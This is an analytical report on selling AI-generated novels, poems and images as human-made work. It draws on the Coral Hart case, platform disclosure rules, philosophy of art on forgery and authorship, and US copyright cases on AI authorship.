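# AI-Made Work Presented as Human-Made: Authenticity, Trust and How People Judge Who Made Something

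## What it means to present machine-made work as human-made

AI systems can now produce novels, songs, pictures and professional documents that pass for human work. Some sellers disclose that a machine made the work, while others claim that a person did, or say nothing and let buyers assume so. Presenting AI-made work as human-made, by statement or by silence, is *passing off* in the everyday sense, not the legal one. It is hard to measure how common this is. Kalau (2026), in *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books*, reports that books heavy with AI-generated content make up a fifth of that catalogue, but the figure includes books whose sellers disclosed the AI use.

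Coral Hart is the pseudonym of a romance writer in Cape Town who began to write with AI in February 2025, after 14 years in publishing. By November 2026 she had produced 370 novels that way under 21 pen names and was advising authors who use AI not to disclose it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item about an interview she gave to the Guardian. (Entangled Text sells an AI writing tool.) An October interview with the news agency AFP, published by The Straits Times as *370 books in 20 months* (2026), gives 371 novels and "more than 10" other pen names.

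Hart told AFP that she sets a book's story concept, style, character details and chapter outlines, and chatbots then write the text. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue, Claude at story structure and Grok at explicit scenes. At first she drafted a paragraph at a time, with two or three prompts for each, but now she drafts the whole book in one sequence. She then runs the draft through AI for structural edits, and again to fix dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes have changed colour. Finally, a human proofreader does some rewriting and removes "AI tells", habits of phrasing that suggest a machine wrote the text. Landymore reports in *“Novelist” Boasts That Using AI She Can Churn Out a New Book* that Hart finished a book in 45 minutes during a video interview with the New York Times in early 2026.

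Landymore reports that Hart sold about 50,000 copies in 2025, from more than 200 novels. By October 2026, Hart's own estimate was more than a million books sold. If both figures are right, she sold about nineteen times as many copies in ten months as in all of 2025, unless the million also includes books she wrote before AI.

Hart told the New York Times that she does not disclose her use of AI because of the stigma, and AFP that she mentions it only when a sales platform requires it. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the rules for Amazon's self-publishing service, require sellers to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations, but not to tell buyers. Hart defends her practice by saying that in 16 years nobody had asked about her creative process, and that people return books they think are rubbish.

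### Four situations

The Hart case combines several things that call for different judgments. The clearest form of passing off is an explicit false claim that a person made the work. In November 2026 the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a novel by Ilona Andrews, after confirming that the art involved generative AI (Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI*, 2026). The author's contract and the art contract both banned generative AI, so nobody had to work out what people normally assume about book covers.

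Saying nothing about AI is different, because no sentence on the product page need be false. Whether it misleads depends on what buyers assume when they see a name on a cover, and that can change. If every reader of cheap romance expected the books to be machine-written, silence would deceive none of them. For now, some sellers evidently think the assumption of a human author is worth money. Elizabeth Ann West co-founded Future Fiction Press, which publishes only AI-generated novels and puts a disclaimer on their Amazon pages. West told the New York Times that a book "sells just fine" if the AI is hidden, a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. Sometimes undisclosed AI use is revealed by accident. Readers of the romance *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a chatbot's reply in the middle of a love scene, with a note that the passage now came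 closer to the style of another writer, J. Bree (404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels*).

A pen name alone deceives hardly anyone, since readers know that writers use them and assume a real person wrote the book. Passing off begins when the seller invents a life for the name, with a biography, a face or a chatty newsletter. Marketers did this long before chatbots, but they had to hire ghostwriters to write each persona's books. Hart runs all of her personas alone. On a podcast in late 2025 she kept saying "we", and explained that she meant herself and "those personalities of pen names", as quoted in Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. She declined to give the New York Times her current pen names, so outsiders cannot check how much of a personality each one has.

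The last and hardest case is work that a real person wrote with some help from AI and published under their own name. The name on the cover is true and the person did real work, but a buyer might want to know how much the AI did, which could be anything from a spelling check to most of the chapters. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026), from a small platform where authors list their books, shows how badly a yes-or-no question fits. Authors who tick the box for AI use must then say where they used it, with choices that include the cover, the story itself, proofreading, outlining, translation and audiobook narration. The platform tells readers that it does not verify the answers.

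People who try to draw a single line between AI-made and human-made work put it in different places. Amazon classes work as AI-generated if an AI tool produced the actual content, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author wrote the text and used AI to polish it or find ideas, the work is AI-assisted and the author doesn't have to tell Amazon. The law professor Noti-Victor (2025), in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, instead asks whether AI generated something at the creative heart of the work. The two tests often agree, but they can differ if a novelist gets the plot, characters and final twist from a chatbot and then writes every sentence. Amazon would class that novel as AI-assisted, while under Noti-Victor's test it may well be AI authorship.

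Hart's case is the reverse, since the outline is hers and chatbots write the prose. In this report, a work is *AI-generated* if AI produced its expressive core, and *AI-assisted* if a person produced that core with help such as spelling, research or brainstorming. Hart's novels are AI-generated by this definition, though she would probably object. According to PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64*, a friendly write-up of a podcast interview, she shapes and refines each draft, puts the human voice back, and warns against leaving deep edits to AI. That seems inconsistent with her telling AFP that AI does the structural editing. In genre romance, though, the emotional beats of the outline may matter more than the sentences, in which case the expressive core is partly hers.

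Even an author who wants to be truthful may not know whether AI was used on their book. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, bestselling writers told Wired anonymously that the biggest publishers were forcing AI tools into the workflow, and that the results included invented quotations. An author who didn't use AI can also find that hard to prove. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, accused of writing the novel *Wild Horse Country* with AI, denies it and points to drafts, research and handwritten notes (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). Such records are good evidence that a person worked on the book, but weaker evidence that no chatbot was used.

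The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that scholars who expect disclosure to bias reviewers against them will go on hiding their AI use whatever the policy. Someone who used a chatbot only to tidy the grammar has the same reason to keep quiet as someone who used it for everything. Kelly Webb-Davies, an AI consultant at Oxford, goes further in *AI disclosure?* (2025), arguing that a writer's use of AI is nobody else's business. Trade bodies also disagree. The Writers' Union of Canada lets members certify books as Human Authored even if AI helped with the research or the outline. Austrian publishers decided that a sticker promising an AI-free book could not work, and wrote a duty to disclose into a model contract instead. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports both decisions.

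### Authenticity and other terms

Shoppers have long faced versions of this problem with ordinary goods, and most of the vocabulary is easier to learn there.

A signed print offered by a dealer has *nominal authenticity* if its origin is the one the dealer states, meaning that the named artist really signed it. Its *provenance* is the record of where it came from and how it was made, which includes the edition number, the gallery's invoice and the list of past owners. A genuine print that loses its paperwork still has nominal authenticity, though it may be impossible to show that it is genuine.

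A work has *expressive authenticity* if it truly expresses the mind or culture of its maker. A hand-knitted jumper has it if the knitter uses a pattern that her island has used for generations and that means something to her. A factory copy lacks it, even if it is honestly labelled. A work can have one kind of authenticity without the other. A romance novel clearly labelled on its cover as AI-written is nominally authentic, whether or not it is expressively authentic. A ghostwritten memoir misstates who wrote it but may still convey its subject's mind fairly well.

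A shopper who pays more for a hand-knitted jumper than for a machine-made one that is just as warm and looks the same has a *process preference*, a preference about how a product is made rather than about the product itself. Noti-Victor borrows the idea from the legal scholar Douglas Kysar and finds two main motives for it in the case of AI: an ethical worry that machines are displacing human labour, and an aesthetic sense that a human maker gives a work something a machine cannot.

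You can buy and eat free-range eggs and still not know whether the hens ever went outdoors, so you have to trust the carton. Economists call a feature that buyers cannot check even after using the product a *credence quality*. "Written by a person" is becoming one too, and Hart's proofreader contributes to this by removing the last traces a reader might have noticed.

*Perceived authorship* is what somebody believes about who or what made a work when nobody has told them. A shopper finds a jumper with no tag, sees that the stitches are slightly uneven, and concludes that a person knitted it. The shopper may be wrong, since a manufacturer can program a machine to knit unevenly. People can also mistake human work for machine work, as Mertens's accusers did if her account is true.

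### How passing off differs from a deepfake

Much public worry about AI fakery concerns factual deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or video of things that never happened. Someone who watches a fabricated clip of a minister taking a bribe comes away with a false belief about an event. A reader of one of Hart's novels, by contrast, knows that the duke is fictional and is wrong only about who invented him.

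Noti-Victor illustrates this contrast with the opening credits of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion*, which premiered in June 2023. Most viewers thought nothing of the angular alien faces in the sequence until the director mentioned that the visuals came from generative AI. In the outcry that followed, some critics called this unethical at a time of labour disputes in Hollywood, and others called it lazy. People objected to how the credits were made, since nobody had thought the aliens were real. Marvel responded that AI had been one tool among many and that no artist had lost a job. In the terms above, the studio moved its description of the credits from AI-generated towards AI-assisted, while the credits themselves stayed the same.

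Deepfakes and hidden AI authorship would need different remedies. A fact-checker can refute a deepfake by showing that the event did not occur, but a novel contains nothing to refute, and its text is the same whoever or whatever wrote it. Noti-Victor therefore treats deepfakes as clearly deceptive and hidden AI authorship as more ambiguous, with harm that depends on whether people care who or what made the work and whether they are entitled to care.

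In professional writing, a false belief about who made a work is harder to separate from a false belief about what the work describes. A house buyer takes a surveyor's name on a report as a reason to think that somebody climbed up and looked at the roof. If a chatbot wrote the report from the estate agent's photographs, the buyer is wrong about the inspection as well as the author.

### What the evidence has to settle

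Presenting machine-made work as human-made raises three questions. The first is whether it harms anyone. Hart's readers wanted a romance, and those who kept the book presumably got one. But Aftermath notes that one critic of AI fiction told the New York Times she would never knowingly pick up a book written by AI, and she can't avoid such books if nobody tells her which ones they are. The second question is how beliefs about who made a work change its value and people's trust in it. Hart raises this about a novel by Thélyson Orélien, which critics had praised before accusations of AI use kept it off the shortlist for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. If readers need a label before they hate a book, she says, perhaps what they hate is AI. The third question is whether anyone can make the truth known when the seller has a reason to hide it and the text may not reveal it.

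No single kind of evidence covers all of this. No experiment could show whether a reader who never finds out has lost anything, so that question needs philosophical argument. Lawyers and economists can work out who owes buyers the truth and who profits from silence. US copyright, for example, does not protect purely machine-made work, which gives sellers one motive to hide how it was made. Experiments can measure how often people guess the maker correctly. In a *label experiment*, people judge the same work but are told different things about its maker. This isolates the effect of belief, including any *disclosure penalty*, the fall in ratings or trust when somebody states that they used AI. Many of these studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, which matters a great deal for the results on guessing and perhaps less for those on labels. Sales data show what people actually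 buy, but analysts must first work out which books are AI-generated, usually with an *automated detector*, software that estimates whether a text, image or recording came from AI. Its results are hard to interpret without the *base rate*, the share of works in the pool that really are AI-generated. If one book in a hundred is AI-generated, and the software catches every one but also flags one human book in a hundred, about half the flagged books are by people. Surveys record what people say they want, which they may not act on. Case reports show how concealment works and how it fails, but they only cover cases where it failed. Trials of labels, detectors and certificates test the remedies, mainly how often they err and whether buyers take notice of them.

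## Philosophical arguments on whether the maker matters

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers of art asked whether people who never learn who really made a work have lost anything, mostly by arguing about forged paintings. The best-known forger is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom the critics had rejected. He planned to paint a fake Vermeer, wait for the experts to praise it, and then humiliate them by confessing. He used badger-hair brushes, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment and worked on old canvases. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a leading authority on Dutch painting called it Vermeer's masterpiece. It made so much money that van Meegeren didn't confess and forged more. He confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy because one of his fakes had turned up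 in Hermann Göring's collection. The philosopher Denis Dutton tells the story in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) and asks why the painting should be taken off the wall when the confession changed nothing that anyone could see in it.

Van Meegeren's forgeries differ visibly from Vermeer's paintings now that people know where to look, so a poem makes a cleaner test of whether the maker matters. Suppose a woman whose brother drowned spends a winter writing a twelve-line elegy, "Low Water". Someone else types "write a short elegy for a drowned brother" into a chatbot, and the model, which has never seen her draft, produces an identical poem, title included. This is extremely unlikely but possible. Neither poem can be better written than the other, so if they differ in worth, the difference must come from how each was made.

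### Origin as beside the point

Alfred Lessing (1965), in *What is wrong with a forgery?*, denied that van Meegeren's confession gave anyone an aesthetic reason to change their mind. He argued that whether a picture is a forgery matters to historians, lawyers and buyers but has no bearing on its beauty, and that people who like a picture less once they learn it is forged are being snobs. He agreed that forgeries lack originality, but he thought originality depends on a work's place in the history of art, not on how it looks. Vermeer developed his way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren adopted it more than two hundred and fifty years later.

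On this view the two copies of "Low Water" are equally good poems. They may well be equally unoriginal, since a short elegy is not an artistic innovation, whoever writes it. But it is hard to see how Lessing could deny originality to a model that was the first to produce a new poetic form. Readers who are told that a machine wrote the poem have no reason to like it less. A seller who hides this may have cheated them, but that is a moral or commercial offence, and it doesn't make their enjoyment of the poem mistaken.

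In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the writer Arthur Koestler describes a friend, Catherine, whose admirer gave her a Picasso line drawing. She took it for a reproduction and hung it on the staircase. When she learned that it was an original, she moved it above the mantelpiece in the drawing room. Neither she nor her friends could see any difference, yet she insisted that she judged pictures by composition, colour and harmony. Koestler argues that this was inconsistent, because if those qualities had settled her opinion, it shouldn't have changed while they stayed the same.

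He defines snobbery as applying the standards of one frame of reference to judgements that belong to another. Catherine wouldn't have been a snob, he says, if she had admitted that a reproduction was just as beautiful and that the original gave her a bigger thrill for other reasons. He compares that thrill to the delight of a twelve-year-old girl who decided that the most beautiful thing in the Greenwich museum was Nelson's bloodstained shirt.

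Koestler also discusses James Macpherson, who in the 1760s published epics that he attributed to Ossian, a legendary Celtic bard of the third century. Samuel Johnson doubted the attribution, and by about 1800 scholars had established that Macpherson wrote most of the text himself. By then Herder and Goethe had admired the poems, which helped start the Romantic movement. Koestler asks whether the change of author's name altered their poetic quality.

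By his rule, a disappointed reader of "Low Water" can say "It moved me because I pictured a woman who had lost her brother", because this admits that the poem's supposed origin was part of the thrill. Saying "Now I see that the last couplet is flat" would be snobbery, because the couplet hasn't changed.

In *The Death of the Author* (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes questioned whether a text needs a maker, and criticized those who explain Baudelaire's poems by his failings as a man. He argued that writers can only recombine earlier writing, so a text is "a tissue of citations" whose parts come together in the reader. That now reads like a loose description of a language model. The American novelist William Gass, in an essay of the same title, objected that Barthes was calling for the author's death while appearing to report it, and many readers do still want to know who wrote what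 they read.

Barthes's argument supports publishing AI-made work anonymously more than publishing it under a false name. He thought that naming an author limits a text's meaning, because readers then look for what that person meant. An "AI-generated" label might limit it in the same way. But a seller who attributes a model's work to an invented poet with a made-up biography creates the kind of author Barthes wanted to get rid of.

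### Differences one may learn to see

Koestler relied heavily on the failures of experts. In 1962 the Fogg Museum at Harvard invited connoisseurs to sort genuine works from fakes, and those who mistook a forgery for a genuine work included the chairman of Princeton's art department and the secretary of the Fogg. The result shows only that these people couldn't see a difference in merit on that day, but Koestler took it as conclusive proof that no layman could see one.

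In *Arte y autenticidad* (the Spanish version of a chapter from his 1968 book *Languages of Art*), Nelson Goodman imagines an original picture hanging on the left and a perfect copy on the right. You know from laboratory tests which is which, but you can see no difference even when you examine them thoroughly. Goodman argues that there is still an aesthetic difference between them for you now. Your knowledge that one is a fake is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see. It also means that you are training yourself to see that difference when you look at the pictures now, so it changes how you ought to look at each one.

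Van Meegeren's career fits this account well. Each fake that the experts accepted became one of the supposed Vermeers they used to judge the next, so their idea of a Vermeer moved closer to van Meegeren's own style. Dutton, who follows Goodman here, thinks the first fake was at least a plausible Vermeer and wonders how anybody fell for some of the later ones. Once scholars had separated van Meegeren's paintings from Vermeer's, anyone could pick out the heavy-lidded, sunken eyes of van Meegeren's figures.

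The argument fails for "Low Water" because the two copies have the same letters in the same order, so there is no difference a reader could learn to see. Goodman accepted this. He called painting autographic, meaning that even the most exact copy of a painting isn't the genuine work, and poetry allographic, meaning that any correctly spelled copy of a poem is genuine. In a 1986 article with Catherine Elgin, he added that it makes no difference who or what produced the copy. So Goodman, who disagrees with Koestler about paintings, agrees with him about poems.

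Part of the argument survives if the reader has more than one poem to go on. With a hundred poems by the woman and a hundred by the model, correctly labelled, she may learn to hear habits in each that she couldn't hear in a single elegy. If the seller has mixed up the labels, she learns from the wrong examples, and her idea of how bereaved people write drifts, as the experts' idea of Vermeer did. That also distorts how she reads poems that people did write.

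The extent of the damage depends on whether there are differences to find between AI-made and human-made work. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports that trained readers did no better than chance at telling a model's poems from human ones. Goodman could reply that they need more practice, but that reply is weak because nobody could ever refute it.

### Works as things that somebody did

Dutton's own reply to Lessing and Koestler doesn't depend on any visible difference. He imagines Smith and Jones listening to a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Smith raves about the pianist's speed and control. Jones then explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks there is something legitimate in this, because Smith was admiring what he took to be ten fingers producing the fast sounds, not the sounds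 as such.

Dutton generalises from this that every work of art, including a painting or a poem, is the product of a performance in which somebody solved problems with the means available. Listeners to Schubert's song "Erlkönig" enjoy its sound, but they also hear how one composer handled Goethe's poem and its three voices. Understanding the song partly means knowing what sort of achievement it is. On this view, forgery is one of several ways to misrepresent an achievement.

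Dutton borrows a thought experiment from John Dewey in which an object taken for a primitive carving turns out to be a natural accident, like a piece of driftwood. We can still call it angular or fragile, but no longer witty or economical, because those words describe what a maker did and the object had no maker.

Suppose the best line of "Low Water" mentions only the brother's boots, still standing by the door. In the sister's poem, this is restraint, because she had a winter's worth of larger things to say and left them out. It is much less clear that the model showed restraint. It differs somewhat from the driftwood, because training on many elegies shaped it to pick words that suit the form, but it may have had nothing to hold back.

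On Dutton's account, disclosure points the reader to a different achievement, which may still deserve some admiration. Smith may come to admire the engineers, and van Meegeren's fakes are impressive as twentieth-century imitations. A reader who knows a machine wrote "Low Water" can likewise admire the model or the people who built it. How much admiration they deserve is a separate question. In a note, Dutton cites the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that if God is as powerful as he is supposed to be, making the Grand Canyon is hardly an achievement, because it was too easy to be impressive. A model that writes an elegy in four seconds invites the same response, and would do so even if it had a mind.

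When the seller hides the machine origin, the reader admires a human achievement that never happened. Dutton thinks an artist can misrepresent an achievement without using a false name. A pianist might announce an improvisation and then play a piece he composed in advance. Although every note is his own, he has misrepresented what he did. A novelist who publishes a chatbot's prose under her real name does the same. But a wrong name can be nearly innocent. If some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, they would need little reassessment, which may be why pen names bother so few people.

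Koestler could answer that achievement is like Nelson's shirts, something people may value so long as they don't confuse it with beauty. Dutton would reply that nobody, except perhaps an infant, ever has the pure experience of surfaces that Koestler has in mind, and that the concept of art includes reference to a work's origins. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Lessing had already granted that originality counts in the history of art. All three writers could agree that van Meegeren achieved less than Vermeer and still disagree about whether that makes the picture worse or only makes the painter less important.

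Gregory Currie treats the maker's achievement as part of the work itself. In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), he holds that a work is a type of action, that of arriving at a certain structure, such as a sequence of words, by a certain route. This route, which he calls the heuristic path, includes the maker's influences, problems and reasoning. Borges's story about Pierre Menard helps show the appeal of this view. Menard, a twentieth-century French writer, sets out to write passages of *Don Quixote* word for word without copying them. The narrator finds a phrase that calls history the mother of truth to be routine rhetoric in Cervantes, but a startling idea in Menard, a contemporary of William James. On Currie's account, the same words reached by different routes are two different works.

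So there are two poems called "Low Water", and a bookseller who offers the machine's poem as the woman's has handed over the wrong one. For Currie, though, the maker's identity doesn't matter. If a twin of the sister on a distant planet lived through the same winter and reached the poem by the same steps, the two of them would have written the same poem. The model's version is a different poem because the model reached it by different steps, and a model that somehow followed the sister's steps would have made her poem.

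David Davies argues in *Art as Performance* (2004) that the work is the particular act, at one place and time, by which somebody settles on the words. He calls the words the focus of appreciation because readers attend to them to appreciate what the maker did. On this view, even the twin makes a separate work. His main argument is that a theory of artworks has to fit the way critics, on reflection, judge and discuss them, and critics care about how and in what circumstances somebody made a thing.

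Neither theory settles whether a model does the kind of thing that makes a text a poem. If it does, disclosure tells the reader which of two poems she has. If it doesn't, there is no second poem, only twelve lines that look like one, and hiding the machine origin is worse than misattributing a poem. Arthur Danto imagined an extreme case in which a centrifuge flings paint at a canvas and by a fluke produces an exact double of *The Polish Rider*, a painting usually attributed to Rembrandt. In *Aesthetic Responses and Works of Art* (1981), he argues that because people respond differently to such look-alikes once they know which one is art, something besides the look of the object must explain the difference.

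These theories are somewhat strange, because people say that they hang paintings on walls, and nobody can hang an event. Davies also appeals to what critics care about, so he would lose his main evidence if critics stopped caring about makers.

### Fisher's case for labels

In *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024), Sarah Fisher offers two sets of reasons for social media platforms to enforce a duty to label content made by generative AI. She starts from what audiences need rather than from what art is.

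Her epistemic reasons concern true belief. She argues that AI content is more often inaccurate, more convincing when it is inaccurate, and wrong in unfamiliar ways. People can often guess at a human liar's motives, but a chatbot that makes up a citation has none. The argument is strongest for pictures and sound. Realistic images used to be mostly recordings of something, and invented ones tended to look like drawings, whereas AI images can be both realistic and false. The argument is weaker for text, and Fisher expected it to need regular revision as the technology improved. It also applies only to content that a reasonable audience could take for fact, which excludes a romance about a duke. "Low Water" is a borderline case, since many readers of a first-person elegy will assume that the brother existed.

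Fisher's expressive reasons concern the mind behind a work. She says people would probably appreciate *Guernica* or *Emma* less if they discovered that generative AI had made them, because part of what they value is the thinking of a person in a particular culture. A label on the machine's elegy would stop readers from crediting it with deep feeling, and let them attend to how it affects them or how imaginative the prompt was. Fisher concedes that appreciating art in the wrong way is a mild harm compared with others that speech can cause.

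She treats free expression as the more fundamental concern. If bots are behind a campaign to protect Brutalist architecture at all costs, people may discount it, because bots have no vote in the matter. She also argues, in what she admits is speculation, that unmarked AI text could erode the expectation of sincerity that assertions and promises depend on. Condolence letters, for example, would lose most of their point if the bereaved assumed that a model had written them.

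Fisher makes an exception that matters for passing off. She thinks that when a person adopts a model's text as their own, for instance by pasting it into a post, it becomes part of their expression and the argument for a label no longer applies. That is plausible for opinions, since somebody who posts a chatbot's paragraph on voting reform can mean every word. It is much less plausible for the machine's poem "Low Water". A man who has lost a brother may mean the poem when he posts it under his own name, but meaning it doesn't give him the skill that readers will credit him with. By Fisher's own reasoning about *Emma*, readers have an interest in knowing that. The exception therefore seems to need a limit, so that a person who adopts a model's words is answerable for them but doesn't get credit for writing them.

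### Whether a model's poem can express anything

Fisher's expressive argument assumes that a model has no mind to express. She acknowledges sceptics who see nothing special in human minds compared with suitably complex machines, and gives two provisional answers. People have experiences, which machines so far lack, and societies give people a standing that they don't give machines. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, gives a further reason, which is that a model's output does seem to aim at something but gets its direction from training data, system design and human feedback. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as when a road sign points to Leeds only because people use it that way. Cao concludes that moving an audience is no longer enough to show that a work had a human creator, and cites Chen and Collins (2026) on AI music that listeners rated about as highly as human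 music for emotional communication.

Others think a work can express emotion without a maker who feels anything. In *The Corded Shell* (1980), the philosopher Peter Kivy pointed to the face of a St Bernard, which looks sad whatever mood the dog is in. He argued that music is sad in a similar way, because it resembles how sad people sound and move. If poems work like that, both copies of "Low Water" express grief, and human origin adds nothing to that expression.

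Another defence appeals to culture. Cao grants that models' abilities rest on what people have collectively made. A work can have expressive authenticity by expressing a culture, not only a single mind. One might then call the machine's elegy an authentic product of the tradition of elegies it learned from, even though no particular person was grieving. The hand-knitted jumper in the previous section doesn't quite support this, because the island pattern means something to the knitter.

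Distinguishing a sad poem from a poem that expresses somebody's sadness resolves much of the dispute. Kivy's theory explains how the machine's poem can be sad, but a reader who wants contact with another mourner can get it only from the sister's copy. Human authorship doesn't guarantee that contact, since poets write elegies for brothers they never had.

*Creating a digital poet*, which describes how a consistent voice emerged from interaction with a model, takes a middle position. It treats authorship as context that may change what a poem means, but that readers can do without. The chance-level result supports the second point. It can't show whether readers who then learn who or what wrote the poem ought to read it differently, which is what Koestler and Dutton disagree about.

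### Whether the prompter is the poet

Philosophers disagree about whether the person who writes a prompt is an author of the output, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) surveys the positions. Irmak and Nawar treat AI outputs as works without an author, while Hurshman and colleagues propose co-authorship between user and system, by analogy with academic papers. Fisher denies that the user is the sole author, because even a specific prompt leaves many fine-grained decisions to the model. By contrast, Cao draws on Caldwell (2023) for the view that people can remain authors of machine-made work by conceiving, selecting and realising it. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) records a related worry that crediting the AI hides the human labour involved. A long, detailed prompt might itself be an authored piece of writing, though *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues that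 copyright in the prompt would not cover the output.

Appropriation artists exhibit other people's images as their own work, sometimes barely altered. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) argues that they count as authors and forgers don't because artists bear ultimate responsibility for whatever objectives they pursue, whereas the nature of forgery determines the forger's central objectives. By this test, the person who typed the one-line prompt could be an author if they had a purpose of their own, such as exhibiting the poem to find out whether visitors mind that AI wrote it. Someone who only wants to produce text that buyers will mistake for human writing seems more like a forger.

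In a variation of the example, the sister uses the model herself. All winter she prompts it and throws drafts away. In January she decides that the poem is about the boots and not the sea, and she ends up with the same twelve lines, none of which she typed. Cao's test suits her case. It adapts the idea of meaningful human control from debates about autonomous weapons, which holds that a system should respond to the reasons of the people in charge. Cao objects that creators often discover some of their reasons as they work.

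Cao asks whether the creator's reasons form and change as the work proceeds, whether she adopts them on reflection, and whether they alter the work's course. She must also be able to reject the system's default direction and take the work elsewhere. Cao adds a minimal tracing requirement, that the result can be traced back to a person. The amount of manual work does not settle the matter, and neither does having the first idea or the final say. A system that predicts the creator's taste cannot stand in for her reasons, since its data may show that she used to like blue but not why blue would be right in this work.

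The sister passes the test, and the person who typed one line fails. Coral Hart, the romance writer whose chatbots draft a whole book in one sequence from her outline, is harder to place. Her reasons shape the outline, but they have little chance to change while the chatbots write the draft, unless they change in revision. Cao doesn't claim that passing the test is enough to make someone an author. The test is also hard to apply in practice because a reader can't tell from the text whether the writer passed. One copy of "Low Water" can pass and an identical copy fail, and a buyer would have to rely on the writer's word to tell them apart.

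### Which objections need a theory of art

Passing off machine work as human-made is wrong partly for reasons that don't depend on any of these theories. Suppose a reader of the machine's elegy believes the drowned brother was real and writes to the supposed poet with condolences. She has a false belief about the world, and the seller either caused it or failed to correct it. Koestler and Lessing could agree that this is wrong and still hold that the deception makes the poem no worse. The same is true of a memoir and of the surveyor's report in the previous section.

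A buyer's preference may be foolish, but that also doesn't entitle a seller to lie about it. Even if Koestler is right and refusing to read AI fiction is pure snobbery, the seller is in the same position as a cook who thinks vegetarianism is silly. The cook still may not tell a vegetarian that beef stock is vegetable stock, even if the vegetarian can't taste the difference. The vegetarian has decided what to eat, and the lie overrides that decision.

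Someone misled into thinking that a human made an AI-made work may be harmed even if she never finds out. Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, and that the unhappiness isn't what makes it bad. Anyone who thinks that only felt experience can harm a person will disagree, but this is a dispute about well-being, and taking a side doesn't require a theory of art. Whether she has a legal complaint is a separate question.

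As the previous section noted, silence misleads only if buyers assume a human author, and that assumption can change. Dutton grants that speeding up piano recordings might one day become accepted practice, with the engineers credited on the sleeve, and that listeners would then adjust what they admired. If AI-written elegies became accepted in the same way, the sister would have to show that she wrote hers herself. Until then, a seller who knows what readers assume and stays quiet to profit from it is not much better than one who lies.

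The claim that the machine's "Low Water" is a worse poem, or no poem at all, depends on something like Dutton's, Currie's or Davies's account of what a work is, and a follower of Lessing can reject all three without contradiction. Saying that it expresses nothing requires rejecting Kivy's view of expression. Someone who signs a prompted poem in good faith, believing, as Irvin might, that whoever supplies the purpose is the author, isn't lying about authorship, though readers may still imagine a winter of drafting that never happened. Experiments can measure how far enjoyment falls when a label reveals a machine, but the fall would look the same whether readers were correcting a mistake about the achievement or being snobs.

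## Legal and economic arguments on whether buyers are harmed

Lawyers and economists want to know whether sellers may profit from not telling a reader that a machine wrote a poem, and who ends up paying. They can leave open whether she is right to think less of the poem once she finds out. The most developed legal argument that buyers lose something is in Jacob Noti-Victor's *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, which begins with the sellers.

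### Why sellers keep quiet

Viewers complained about the *Secret Invasion* credits only after the director volunteered that AI had made the visuals. A studio watching this would conclude that it is better off saying nothing. Noti-Victor adds that many people seem to rate work labelled "AI-generated" as inferior even when they can't tell from the work itself that AI made it.

US copyright law gives sellers another reason to present AI-made work as human-made, because only a human can be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by applying to register an image with his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2023. An appeals court agreed in 2025, noting that the Copyright Act refers to an author's widow, children and heirs. Thaler also argued that he owned the image as an employer owns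 an employee's work, but the court held that there was nothing to own without a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

Thaler had said from the start that no person contributed to the image, so the case didn't settle how much a person must do. The Copyright Office sets a strict standard. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. It also holds that even detailed prompts don't make the prompter an author, because the link between prompt and output is too loose. In the Engelberg Center's *Conspicuous Consumers*, a recording of an October 2025 panel at New York University, Noti-Victor explains that the Office relies partly on a case about a living garden, where nature rather than the gardener supplied the expression.

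Under this rule, most of the text of Coral Hart's novels is probably in the public domain in the United States, because chatbots draft it from her outlines. A rival who knew which sentences the chatbot wrote could reprint them, and disclosure would help the rival identify them. Noti-Victor told the panel that film studios don't want "Swiss cheese copyrights", in which a competitor may take the screenplay but not the rest. He expects some of them to avoid AI for that reason. The rule may also lead less scrupulous companies to hide their use of AI.

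Silence about AI use can work because the finished text seldom shows which parts are protected. Courts used to identify unprotected material, such as facts and stock ideas, by reading the work. Noti-Victor (2026), in *Copyright Litigation After Generative AI*, argues that they now also need the prompts, outputs and editing records. He proposes that plaintiffs who can't produce them should have to prove closer copying. In the 2025 article he also suggests using the doctrine of copyright misuse, under which a publisher that claims a chatbot's prose as human work could lose the power to enforce its copyright even in the parts people wrote.

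### What buyers lose, according to Noti-Victor

Noti-Victor argues that hidden AI use harms buyers partly because they care how a work was made. He cites worry about jobs, the wish for a human touch, and fans who may buy a song because they think a particular singer recorded it. He compares these preferences to a taste for fair-trade coffee. He told the panel that buyers probably care more about authenticity than about jobs. He also acknowledged a darker reading, in which "human-made" becomes a status symbol, like artisanal beer.

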